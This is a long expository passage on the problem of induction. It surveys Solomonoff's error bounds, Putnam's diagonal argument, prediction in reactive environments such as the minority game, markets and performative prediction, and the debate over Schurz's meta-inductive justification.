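If the true pattern involves no chance, the learner can make only a limited number of wrong predictions. Suppose it always predicts the state with more weight behind it. Each wrong prediction then rules out at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1, so at most 2^(−m) remains after m errors. The true pattern is never ruled out and keeps its weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so m can't be greater than K(μ). If a 50-bit program can produce the pattern, the learner makes at most 50 errors, even if the game never ends.

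In 1978 Solomonoff proved a more general result, which also covers patterns that involve chance. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states it in a form equivalent to

Σ E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + constant

M_t is the learner's probability for A in round t, and μ_t is the true probability given the same record. E is the average over the records that the true pattern could produce, and Σ is the sum over all rounds. ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35.

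An infinite sum of squared gaps can be finite only if the gaps shrink towards zero. In an environment where A has a steady chance of 80 percent, the learner will keep getting some rounds wrong, but its estimate will approach 80 percent. The theorem requires only that some program can calculate the true probabilities. The rounds don't have to be exchangeable, and the future doesn't have to resemble the past.

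### What a switch costs

A sequence that follows one rule for n rounds and another rule afterwards is itself a single pattern. A program for it needs the old rule, the number n and the new rule, so

K(μ) ≤ K(old rule) + K(n) + K(new rule) + constant

According to Hutter, describing the number n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant. That is about 17 bits for a switch near round 1,000 and 29 for one near round 1,000,000. Each bit raises the limit on wrong predictions by at most one, so a switch near round 1,000 raises it by about 17, plus the number of bits needed to describe the new rule and some constants. After the same switch, a learner using Laplace's rule has to see a thousand Bs before it stops predicting A.

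Every further switch at an unrelated time adds another number and another rule. If the switches are random and come at a rate a program could calculate, the learner's probabilities will still approach the true ones. But if the environment keeps switching forever and no program could calculate the switch times or their probabilities, K(μ) is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The learner recovers after a switch but does not predict it. After n As in a row, it gives B a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most values of n, that probability is at most about 1/n, so in round 1,001 the learner confidently predicts A, just as the chicken did.

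Some large numbers have very short descriptions, and the formula makes a change in the pattern slightly more probable after a run of such a length. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, the learner assigns a higher probability to a B after 1,000,000 As than after 982,093. Hutter admits that this looks odd but points out that things do sometimes happen on notable dates, such as the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. The difference in probability is far too small to change the prediction.

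In the mild game, a limit on the total number of errors is a strong guarantee. It helps little in the lethal game unless the limit is zero, and the argument can't establish a limit of zero for any pattern that the learner initially considers less likely than rival patterns.

### How much error is still to come?

An agent that has already played a thousand rounds cares about the errors ahead of it. For this, Hutter gives a "future bound". Given the record of the first n rounds, the expected error in all later rounds is at most

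[K(μ | record) + K(n)] · ln 2 + constant

The error here is the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the learner's probabilities with the square roots of the true probabilities. K(μ | record) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true pattern, given the record as input.

Hutter's example is an environment that repeatedly shows the same complicated picture. If describing the picture takes a million bits, the limit on total error is also around a million, which is too high to be useful. But once the learner has seen the picture, a program with access to the record only has to copy it, so K(μ | record) is tiny and few errors remain.

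A switch has the opposite effect. Suppose the first thousand rounds are all A and a complicated new rule takes over in round 1,001. The record doesn't help describe the new rule, so the limit on future error is about as high as if the learner had no record.

Rathmanner and Hutter say that the future bound accounts for Hume's uniformity principle by measuring how far the future departs from the past, rather than by assuming the principle holds. This is correct, but the bound doesn't help a learner judge its own safety, because K(μ | record) depends on the true pattern, including rounds the learner has not seen. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that, in general, we cannot know how similar the future will be to the past.

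The limit on total error is also only an average over possible records, so the future error is small for most records but not all, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes. The bound needs an extra term such as K(n) to allow for this.

### A learner that nobody can run

Solomonoff's learner meets Putnam's first requirement, so by Putnam's argument it can't meet the second. No program can calculate its predictions. To find the weights exactly, we would have to know which programs will reproduce the record, and some programs run forever without showing whether they will. The error bound relies on the learner assigning every record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true pattern assigns it. Hutter states a theorem that no computable learner can do this for all computable patterns.

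Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous by relaxing what counts as computable. He considered all the assignments of probabilities to whole records that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise and come as close as we like to the true value. Unlike the class of strictly computable assignments, this class contains a mixture of all its members. The mixture seems to avoid Putnam's conclusion, since it is a learner that does about as well as any of its rivals and is no harder to calculate.

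Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's predictor does not escape Putnam's diagonal argument. To predict whether A comes next, an agent needs the probability of A given the record, which is the probability of the record followed by A, divided by the probability of the record. The estimates of both probabilities only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall, and an agent watching it can't tell whether the current value is close to the final one.

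A version of Putnam's procedure proves that no program can approximate the predictions themselves from below. Suppose a program could. We could then write As until the estimated probability of another A rises above one half, which must happen eventually because the learner can learn "A for ever". We would then write a B, return to writing As until the estimate passes one half again, write another B, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the learner is wrong about every one of these Bs, so it never settles on the right predictions, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

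Being even more lenient doesn't help. If we accept predictions that a program reaches only in the limit, with estimates that may go up and down on the way, Putnam's original procedure works against this larger class of predictors. Sterkenburg shows that every further relaxation of the same kind also fails, and concludes that "Putnam's argument stands".

Defenders reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for systems that learn. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess. Playing perfectly would require searching a game tree too large for any computer, but programs that search a small part of the tree can beat the world champion. Rathmanner and Hutter also list several practical methods that approximate Solomonoff's learner, including some based on file compression.

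In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg makes two objections to the advice to approximate the ideal. First, a real agent has to stop calculating at some point and choose. If it follows a computable rule for when to stop, it is a computable predictor, and it loses the ability to learn every computable pattern, which was the reason for admiring the ideal. Second, the advice rules nothing out, because every computable method counts as an approximation on some all-purpose computer.

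Simplicity also depends on the choice of computer. Changing the computer alters the complexity of every sequence by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. This raises Goodman's puzzle again. A computer could have the basic symbols C and D, where C means A in the first thousand rounds and B afterwards. On this computer "C for ever" has a very short program, while the program for "A for ever" has to specify round 1,000. After a thousand As, a learner that uses this computer will expect a B.

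Hutter lists this dependence on the computer among the theory's problems, and adds that predictions from short records, such as the ten As, can be arbitrary. Hutter proposes including everything we already know in the learner's record, which makes the choice of computer matter less. This brings the theory closer to Norton's view that the facts of a subject justify inductive inferences about it, but it doesn't explain how anyone first learned those facts.

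It's also unclear how much of the learner's success comes from preferring simplicity. Sterkenburg points out that the learner converges on the truth because it gives every computable pattern some weight. A prior that favoured complicated patterns would also converge, provided it left none out. Hutter argues that the simplicity weights are still the best available, because any other prior that a short program can specify has an error limit that is lower by at most a constant. If both are right, a preference for simplicity can affect how soon a learner succeeds on a given pattern, but not whether it succeeds. Neither argument shows that simple patterns are more likely to be true.

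Real learning systems do have particular kinds of simplicity bias. Sterkenburg discusses work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who set a neural network's parameters at random and found that it computed simple functions, as measured by a file-compression method, far more often than complicated ones. They suggest that this helps explain why such networks do well on structured data. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees it as a particular bias that suits one kind of data, not as evidence of a universal method.

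None of this contradicts Solomonoff's theorem. If some program can calculate the true probabilities, the ideal learner's total expected error is finite, however often the pattern changes. Hutter thinks this condition is safe to assume, because a physical system that no program could describe would refute a widely held thesis about computation. Sterkenburg regards it as another assumption about the world, and one that is hard to assess. The chapter quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knew, nature is not bound by the limits on what statisticians can compute.

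## What happens when the environment reacts to the predictor?

So far the agent's choices have made no difference to the environment. Even the sequence from Putnam's procedure is the same whether or not anyone plays against it. In a reactive environment, the next state depends on what agents predict or do. A forecast of heavy traffic on one road sends drivers down others, and a tip about a cheap share raises its price. A regularity in such an environment can vanish because people notice it and act on it.

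### Matching pennies

The simplest reactive environment is an opponent. In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose A or B. One wins if the choices match, and the other if they differ. For the player who wants a match, this is the two-option game with a rival choosing the state. If that player follows a fixed rule and the rival has worked it out, the rival wins every round.

Suppose the agent instead chooses A at random with probability p. A rival who knows p, but not how each draw has come out, will show whichever state the agent chooses less often. The agent then wins with probability

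min(p, 1 − p)

The agent can guarantee itself the highest win rate by choosing between the two states with equal odds. It then wins half the rounds on average whatever the rival does, because its choice has an even chance of matching either state. Knowing that the agent is tossing a coin doesn't help the rival, provided each toss stays secret until both have chosen.

Tossing a coin also prevents the agent from winning more than half the rounds on average. Against a rival who shows A 80 percent of the time, always choosing A would win 80 percent of rounds, while the coin would still win 50 percent. But an agent that starts exploiting the bias becomes predictable again, and the rival may have shown A so often to encourage this. In the lethal game, an agent whose rule the rival knows dies in the first round. Tossing a coin gives it an even chance of surviving each round, so it is still unlikely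 to last long.

### The El Farol bar

People can also make a prediction false by acting on it, even when nobody intends to. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to a bar, based on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays home if they expect more. They can't consult one another and know only how many came in earlier weeks.

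Suppose all 100 people deciding whether to go to the bar trust the same forecast of attendance. If the forecast is 30, everyone goes, and if it is 80, nobody does, so the forecast is wrong either way. A more sophisticated forecasting method would fail in the same way once everyone used it. Arthur concluded that there is no correct method for people to deduce, because the best forecast depends on which methods the others are using.

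Arthur wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules and gave each of 100 simulated agents a random handful. If attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, the rule "same as last week" forecasts 35, and "same as five weeks ago" forecasts 76. Each agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate, so an agent following the first rule would go and one following the second would stay at home.

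Average attendance always converged to 60. Cycles didn't last, because agents who expected a crowd based on a past cycle stayed home, which helped prevent the crowd. On average, about 40 percent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and the rest forecast fewer, but the rules in each group kept changing.

Arthur argues that the mix of rules in use corrects itself. If 70 percent of them forecast more than 60 for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that forecast numbers near 30 would then look accurate, and more agents would use them and go to the bar. He admitted that this argument is hard to make mathematically exact. It also requires some variety among the rules, because if they could only forecast numbers below 60, all 100 agents would come every week.

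The simulated bar did have a pattern, because once Arthur had set the starting conditions and assigned the rules, the program determined attendance in every later week. A single agent with a copy of the program could have used it to decide when to go, but if all 100 had relied on it, it would have failed like any other shared forecast. Knowing that attendance averages 60 doesn't help an agent decide whether to go on a particular Thursday.

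### The minority game

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), by the physicists Challet and Zhang, simplifies the bar problem to a game in which an odd number of players each choose A or B, and those on the less popular side get a point. The players learn only which side won, and each remembers the last M results. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible memory. With M equal to 3, there are eight possible memories and 2^8, or 256, strategies. With M equal to 5, there are more than four billion strategies. Each player holds a few strategies drawn at random and uses the one that would have scored best so far.

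In simulations with 1,001 players, the number choosing A kept swinging around one half. At most 500 players can win a round, and large swings waste winning places. The swings shrank as the players' memory grew from 6 results to 8 and then 10, although every player was only pursuing its own score. If all the players tossed coins, about 488 would win in an average round. According to *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, players can collectively beat that figure when

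2^(M+1) ≈ N × S

where N is the number of players and S the number of strategies each one holds. For 1,001 players with five strategies each, that means a memory of about 11 results.

The longer the game ran, the closer together the average scores of all the strategies became, so no individual strategy stayed ahead. A group that always chooses A gains no lasting advantage either, because the other players find that A wins less often and adjust. Players who often switched strategies tended to score worse, as one would expect if a strategy's past score is a poor guide to its next one. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* describes a phase of the game, below a critical point, in which no information available to the strategies helps predict the next minority.

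Challet and Zhang also tried replacing the worst player at intervals with a copy of the best, randomly changing one of the copy's strategies. The swings shrank over time. When they left out the random change, copies of a single player filled the population and the waste was enormous. In a last experiment, a copy could also remember one more or one fewer past result than the original. Average memory rose from 2 results and then levelled off, at a higher value in a population of 1,001 than in one of 101. How much memory a player needs therefore depends on the competition, even though the rules stay the same.

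### Are markets anti-inductive?

Financial markets are the obvious place to look for such effects outside a simulation. In *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 10/11 on the next flip. Yudkowsky writes that in finance, if everyone else saw the same flips, the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty.

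The coin was a deliberate exaggeration, with heads standing for an above-market return. The argument behind it is that every buyer needs a seller. If everybody expects a share to be worth much more next month, nobody will sell it at today's price, so the price rises now until a fall is a real possibility too. Everyone knows that house prices have always gone up, so knowing it gives a buyer no advantage over other buyers. Yudkowsky's historical example is the Dow Jones index, which tended to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays until someone published the pattern.

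A comment signed "behemoth" under Yudkowsky's essay narrows the claim by pointing out that events can stay predictable even when price changes are not. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the eleventh flip of a coin is heads. After nine heads in nine flips, Laplace's rule makes its fair price 10/11 of a dollar. If the tenth flip is heads, the price rises to 11/12, and if it is tails, the price falls to 10/12. The rise is ten times as likely as the fall but only a tenth as large, so the expected change is zero. Traders therefore can't expect to profit from buying the ticket at its fair price, even though the coin is still biased toward heads.

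Another reader, "dankane", notes that a pattern disappears only if somebody can make money by trading on it. Two shares in the same company will keep moving together no matter how many people know that they do.

Yudkowsky had suggested that mortgage defaults became more correlated because investors believed they were uncorrelated and bought mortgages in bulk. In a third comment, "Vilhelm_S" replied that the defaults had been correlated all along and the models were bad. If so, investors' beliefs did not cause the correlation, and the regularity they relied on had never existed.

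### Before and after publication

When a trading rule stops working, traders' reactions to it may not be the cause. Researchers who test a thousand worthless predictors on old share prices can expect about 50 to pass a test at the 5 percent level by luck. Mistaking such noise for a pattern is called overfitting, and an overfitted predictor will fail on new data even if nobody ever trades on it.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate the effects of overfitting from those of investors' reactions. They collected 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 published studies. For each predictor, they followed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst, and compared the portfolio's returns over three periods.

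| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the original study | 323 months | 0.582% |
| From the end of the study's data to publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| From publication to 2013 | 156 months | 0.264% |

After allowing for differences between predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns were 26 percent lower in the second period than in the first, and 58 percent lower in the third. Overfitting should lower returns as soon as the original data end, before most investors have heard of the predictor, so it can account for at most the 26 percent drop, and for less if some traders had already read drafts. The remaining 32 percentage points are the estimated effect of investors learning from the published work.

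Other changes fit this account. Trading in the relevant stocks increased after publication, and so did bets against those with poor predicted returns. Returns fell to lower levels for predictors whose stocks were cheap and relatively safe to trade. McLean and Pontiff also found larger declines for predictors that had looked best in the original data, but overfitting would produce that as well, because the results most inflated by luck would tend to fall the most.

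The exact split is somewhat uncertain. In McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which used 82 predictors, the decline due to overfitting was only about 10 percent and the total decline after publication was about 35 percent. Predictors found by mechanically searching past data have also lost about half their returns outside the period searched, much as published ones have, which makes it harder to attribute most of the decline to publication.

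About 42 percent of the original return remained after publication, so Yudkowsky's remark that whatever people believe in "stops being real" is too strong for these data. Some of the remaining return may be a reward for bearing risk, which investors have no reason to compete away just because it has been publicized, and some may persist because trading on it costs too much.

### When predictions settle

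An environment's reaction can also help a prediction come true. If a bank expects many borrowers to default, it charges them more interest, which causes more of them to default. The bank then fits a new model to the new defaults, and using that model changes the outcomes again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when this repeated retraining settles on a stable model.

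Suppose the default rate is 10 percent plus half the rate the bank forecasts. The bank first forecasts 10 percent and sees 15. It then forecasts 15 and sees 17.5, then forecasts 17.5 and sees 18.75. The forecasts approach 20 percent, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues would call a model that forecasts 20 percent performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it brings about returns the same model.

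They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε (epsilon) is an upper limit on how far the outcomes shift for each unit of change in the model. γ (gamma) is a lower limit on how sharply the penalty for errors curves upwards around its minimum, and β (beta) is an upper limit on how fast the penalty's slope changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single-number forecast with squared error as the penalty, β/γ is 1. In the bank's case ε is one half, so the distance halves each time. Perdomo and colleagues also gave examples in which retraining never converges because just one of the assumptions fails. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining converges in a wider range of cases when it also uses data from earlier versions of the model.

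A stable forecast can be a bad one. The bank's forecast of 20 percent matches the default rate, but the forecast itself has doubled that rate. If the bank forecast no defaults, only 10 percent of borrowers would default, and its average squared error would fall from 0.16 to 0.10. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable and the best models are close together when the environment reacts weakly enough. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves by example that when the environment reacts more strongly, the only stable model can be the worst one available.

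The condition also rules out sudden jumps. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the environment acts like the rival in matching pennies. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is one half or more, and 1 if it is less. No forecast is stable, and retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Jumps are common in practice because institutions often act on a cutoff. For example, schools may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set figure.

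Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed the condition on how the environment reacts by letting the learner randomise. A learner's regret is how much worse it has done than the best single model in hindsight, and their method starts with a learner whose average regret shrinks towards zero. After T rounds, the learner draws one of its T models at random for each prediction. On the data that this mixture brings about, no single model would have an expected error lower than the mixture's by more than the regret divided by T.

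The result holds for any reaction, including jumps, because such learners keep their regret low even against an opponent who sees each model before responding. It requires a penalty for which a low-regret learner exists, such as squared error. Finding a single stable model without randomising is much harder. Such a model may not exist, and Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that even under smooth reactions the search can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing equilibria in games.

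In the example with the jump, a low-regret learner can forecast the average of all outcomes so far. If its first forecast is one half or more, the next ones are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, approaching one half. The outcomes alternate between 0 and 1. An observer could predict them perfectly, but if the learner forecast the same thing, the outcome would change.

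## If no rule is reliable, can one still be the best available?

A method can be the best available and still perform poorly. Tossing a coin in matching pennies wins only half the rounds, yet no other way of playing guarantees more. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) distinguishes reliability from optimality. A prediction method is reliable if its success rate stays above some threshold that is better than chance, and optimal if it does at least as well as every competing method. Nobody can prove in advance that induction is reliable, because in some possible environments every method fails. One method may still be optimal in those environments.

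### Reichenbach's wager

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought Hume demanded too much by assuming that we can justify an inductive inference only by showing that its conclusion is true. *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* gives the example of a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. The operation is the right choice, even though it may fail. But the doctor's knowledge comes from earlier inductions, so to justify induction itself, Reichenbach needed a similar argument that didn't rely on induction.

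Reichenbach defined the aim of induction as finding series of events whose frequencies approach a limit. His method, the straight rule, expects the frequency observed so far to continue, and is the member of Carnap's family with λ equal to 0. If an event's frequency has a limit, then by definition the observed frequency eventually gets and stays as close to it as we like. If there is no limit, no method can find one. The straight rule therefore achieves the aim if any method can, and he called the result "the best wager we can lay".

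The argument works, but finding the limit may not help an agent much. Carnap's other rules with a finite λ converge to the same limits, and so does a rule that gives absurd estimates for a million rounds and then follows the straight rule. The agent also can't tell when its estimate is close to the limit. If the environment shows A a thousand times and then B forever, the long-run frequency of A is zero, but after a thousand rounds the straight rule puts it at 100 percent.

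A sequence can be perfectly predictable even if the frequency of each outcome has no limit. Suppose the environment shows one A, two Bs, four As, eight Bs and so on, doubling the length of each run. The share of As swings between about two thirds and one third forever. Every method fails here by Reichenbach's standard, but anyone who notices the doubling can predict every round.

Critics usually make the point with a clairvoyant. *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction* (Schurz, 2021) explains that a clairvoyant might foresee every toss of a fair coin, while someone using induction would be right only half the time. Reichenbach had said that we would test soothsayers inductively, by counting their successes, and that if a soothsayer's success rate were high enough, we would infer that it would stay high. The philosopher Brian Skyrms objected that this shows that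 an inductivist could recognise a clairvoyant, but not that the inductivist could then predict as well as the clairvoyant does.

### Copying the leader

Schurz fills this gap by applying induction to prediction methods. He calls this meta-induction, and distinguishes it from object-induction, which extends patterns in events. A meta-inductive learner chooses or weights the methods in a pool by their past success, so it must be able to see each method's current prediction and past record. The pool can include a clairvoyant, because the learner doesn't have to understand how any of the methods works.

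The simplest version copies whichever method has the best record so far. This works well if one method eventually takes the lead and keeps it, but the copier can be wrong every time in an adversarial environment. This happens if the pool contains only "always A" and "always B", the copier chooses A when they are tied, and the environment always shows the opposite of the copier's choice.

| Round | Points so far for "always A" | Points so far for "always B" | Copier's choice | State shown |
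|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | B |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | A |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | A | B |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | B | A |

After a hundred rounds, "always A" and "always B" have 50 points each and the copier has none. Putnam's procedure defeated Laplace's rule with the same sequence. With this pool, the copier and Laplace's rule always make the same choice, because both go with the state that has appeared more often.

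A cleverer way of choosing which method to copy wouldn't help, because the same trick works against any learner that has to name A or B outright. Sterkenburg notes in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that one of the two constant methods will still be right in at least half the rounds, since every state is either A or B.

### Spreading the weight

The remedy is for the learner to hedge by predicting a probability for A. Its score for the round is the probability it gave to the state that appeared. For example, a prediction of 0.7 scores 0.7 if the state is A and 0.3 if it is B.

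After n rounds, each method M has a total score S(M). The learner gives each method a weight proportional to

exp(η × S(M))

and divides these weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. Its next prediction is the weighted average of the methods' predictions. The number η (eta) is the learning rate. With m methods in the pool, Schurz sets it to

η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1))

Suppose that after ten rounds "always A" has 7 points and "always B" has 3. Then η is 0.71, and the four-point lead gives "always A" about 17 times the weight of "always B" (exp(0.71 × 4) ≈ 17). The learner therefore gives A a probability of about 94 percent. If the scores were 70 and 30 after a hundred rounds, the probability would be above 99.99 percent.

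This learner scores about 45 points in a hundred rounds against the sequence that ruined the copier, compared with 50 for each constant method. The two methods are never more than one point apart, so the learner's prediction stays close to one half once η is small. In general, the learner does badly only when the methods to which it gives most of its weight also do badly.

Schurz, drawing on results from machine learning, gives this limit on the learner's average regret per round, measured against the best single method in its pool:

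best method's average score − learner's average score ≤ 1.77 × √(ln m / n)

The limit holds for every sequence of events and every finite pool of methods, even if some methods' predictions are chosen to mislead the learner. It requires that the penalty for an average of several predictions never exceed the average of their separate penalties.

The table gives the limit for a pool of ten methods. The last column supposes that the best method averages 0.70 points per round.

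| Rounds | Limit on average regret | Limit on total regret | Learner's guaranteed average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 27 points | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.085 | 85 points | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.0085 | 849 points | 0.69 |

After a hundred rounds, the guarantee is weaker than what an agent could expect from tossing a coin. These are worst cases, but the guarantee can take many rounds to become useful. The total regret may also keep growing even though the average per round shrinks.

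The square root comes from a compromise over the learning rate. If η stays fixed for n rounds, the total regret is at most

(ln m)/η + ηn/8

A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to favour good methods. A large η shrinks that term but makes the second one large, because the learner reacts too strongly to luck and becomes much like the copier. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln m / n), which limits the average regret to about 0.71 × √(ln m / n). Schurz's version adjusts η during the game, so the learner doesn't need to know the game's length in advance, but the constant rises from 0.71 to 1.77.

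Other scoring rules allow a stronger guarantee. Sterkenburg shows that if the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the state that appeared, weighting by past score with η equal to 1 is the same as Bayes' rule with equal prior weights. The learner's probability for the whole record is the average of the m methods' probabilities, so it is at least 1/m of the best method's. In logarithms, this means that the learner's total regret is at most ln m, or 2.3 for ten methods, however long the game lasts. Solomonoff's learner applies the same idea to an infinite pool, with unequal starting weights.

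### When the agent must choose

An agent in the two-option game can't choose "94 percent A", but it could choose A with a probability of 94 percent. The limit would then apply to its expected score. As in matching pennies, the environment must not be able to respond to the outcome of the random draw. Schurz's *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023) treats this condition as unacceptable in an answer to Hume, because it is an assumption about the environment.

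Schurz's alternative is a group of meta-inductivists who divide their choices in proportion to the prediction. If the prediction is 0.7, seven out of ten choose A and three choose B. Rounding adds at most 1/(2k) to the average regret of a group of k, or 0.05 for a group of ten. This works even if outcomes can depend on the choices, but the guarantee covers the group's average success, not any particular member's. Sterkenburg thinks letting a single learner predict probabilities is simpler and more general.

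Neither version helps in the lethal game, where a limit of 85 lost points over a thousand rounds is no protection.

### The best of what?

The guarantee covers only how well the learner does compared with the methods in its pool. If the environment alternates strictly between A and B, a learner with only "always A" and "always B" in its pool will do about as well as a coin toss, even though the sequence is easy to predict. Schurz accepts that meta-induction can't succeed without competent methods to work with, and recommends adding it to the methods an agent already has.

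Adding methods to the pool raises the limit on regret slowly at first. Going from ten methods to a thousand triples ln m, which makes the limit about 1.7 times as large. But an agent can't protect itself against everything by including a method for every possible sequence. Over n rounds there are 2^n such sequences, so ln m is about 0.69n and the limit on average regret is 1.47, however long the game lasts. A limit above 1 guarantees nothing, because no learner can fall more than 1 point per round behind.

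Methods may also join the pool later. Schurz has a version of the theorem for pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that justifying induction requires a form of optimality that still holds as the pool grows, since people can always propose new methods.

Regret also sets a low standard after a pattern change. If a thousand Bs follow a thousand As, "always A" and "always B" are each right half the time, so a learner that is right about every A and wrong about every B has no regret. A measure called tracking regret is stricter, because it compares the learner with the best sequence of methods.

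### Does the theorem justify induction?

So far, nothing favours ordinary induction over clairvoyance. Schurz's second step is empirical. Inductive methods have been more successful than non-inductive ones up to now, so a meta-inductivist will give them more weight. Schurz claims that this avoids Hume's circle, because a mathematical theorem, not induction's own past success, supports relying on track records.

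The theorem supports that practice as a policy over many rounds. It gives less support for following the policy in any particular round, because an agent that ignored it once in a thousand rounds would raise its average regret by at most 0.001. Sterkenburg raises the related worry that long-run optimality is compatible with any prediction in the next round. In Sterkenburg's view, the limits for shorter games at least rule out large early errors, and how far they justify a particular prediction depends partly on how strongly the evidence favours one method.

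Favouring a method also does not guarantee following it. Induction could have the largest single weight, say 10 percent, while eighteen other methods with 5 percent each all predict the opposite. Sterkenburg therefore thinks the argument needs a stronger empirical premise, that science has done so much better than its rivals that the meta-inductivist's prediction nearly matches science's.

Even with that premise, Sterkenburg argues, we are justified only in following induction now. A method with an excellent record may start to fail tomorrow, and the meta-inductivist would then begin to abandon it. For the same reason, Sterkenburg (2021), in *On Explaining the Success of Induction*, denies that the argument entitles Igor Douven to assume an environment friendly to induction in his evolutionary simulations. Sterkenburg still considers this limited justification important, since the practical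 question is whether to trust science or its rivals today.

Schurz's 2024 reply divides the objection into two parts. The first is that the justification depends on present evidence and could lapse. Schurz agrees, and says the same is true of every scientific theory. The second is that the justification covers only the next event. Schurz takes this more seriously because the standard theorem concerns predictions one round ahead.

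To go further, Schurz has methods compete at predicting distant events, such as ice ages, which come about 100,000 years apart. The contest can use past events that played no part in designing the methods, so nobody has to wait for the results. Schurz argues that if the combined forecast turns out to be approximately exchangeable, meaning that the order of the observations hardly matters, we may expect the same probabilities to hold in later rounds. This approximate exchangeability must appear in many contests on varied sequences, so that nobody can produce it by designing methods to fit a particular record.

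The pool must also contain methods that would reveal a change. Suppose the chance of an event will jump from 10 to 90 percent fifty rounds from now. The straight rule would predict well at short range and badly at long range, while a method that always gives the event a high probability would do the reverse. The learner would therefore weight the two methods differently at different ranges, and the learner's forecasts would not be exchangeable. This is why Schurz requires the pool to include a basic inductive rule and a constant method for each possible outcome.

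This test can detect a change only if the scored contests include outcomes from after a change of that kind. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance for the first thousand rounds and a 20 percent chance afterwards. Contests held within the first thousand rounds would give no sign of the switch, and just before it the agent would meet Schurz's conditions for expecting the 80 percent chance to continue. Schurz could reply that the agent was justified on the evidence it had. By Russell's standard, the chicken was also justified in at most this sense.

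Schurz also accepts that a method's past successes can support a generalisation only over the span of time for which we can test predictions, which may be very long but isn't infinite. That may be enough for "All ravens are black", which biologists usually mean to apply to the foreseeable future. But to conclude that salt will always dissolve in water, we have to treat this as a law of nature that explains what we have observed. Schurz says that such inferences to an explanation need a separate justification, which is harder to give.

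### Passing justification down a level

Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, denies that the argument supports object-induction even for the next round. If a coin toss gives the same prediction as careful scientific reasoning, the agreement is an accident and doesn't make coin-tossing a justified method. Likewise, if induction has a good record, it is because of how the world is structured, not because induction works the same way as meta-induction. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, replies that the principle Henderson attacks is too strong, and that a much weaker condition on how closely the methods agree is enough.

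Henderson's example shows that two methods can make the same prediction without sharing a justification. This matters little to an agent that only has to choose between A and B. If it has reason to follow the meta-inductive prediction, and that prediction is A, it has the same reason to choose A, whether or not object-induction is itself justified.

Schurz also has to explain why an agent should believe a prediction it has reason to act on. An agent could follow the best method available and still suspend judgement, especially if that method is only slightly better than guessing. Schurz answers that an agent forced to act will behave as if it had certain degrees of belief. Coherence then requires it to adopt the probabilities it has reason to act on. This applies to observable events that matter for the agent's choices, so someone who uses Newton's laws to predict a planet's position doesn't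 have to believe in gravitational forces.

### Which method has the good record?

In *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi (2025) accepts the theorem for the sake of argument and raises two problems for the empirical step. The first is that we can't check induction's record until we know which methods count as inductive. We can't settle that by looking only at fields where induction does well and calling whatever works there "induction".

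Schurz and Paul Thorn have suggested using Norton's theory to identify the inductive methods in each field. Bakshi replies that the two approaches judge inferences differently. For Norton, Marie Curie's conclusion about radium chloride was good as soon as she drew it, because chemistry justified it. A meta-inductivist would have had no reason to favour her method until it had built up a record. Sterkenburg avoids the question of which methods count as inductive by treating scientific method as a single competitor to horoscopes and demagogues, and assuming we can tell them apart. The learner weights each method by score alone, so it can work without the label "inductive", but anyone who wants to conclude that induction is justified needs that label.

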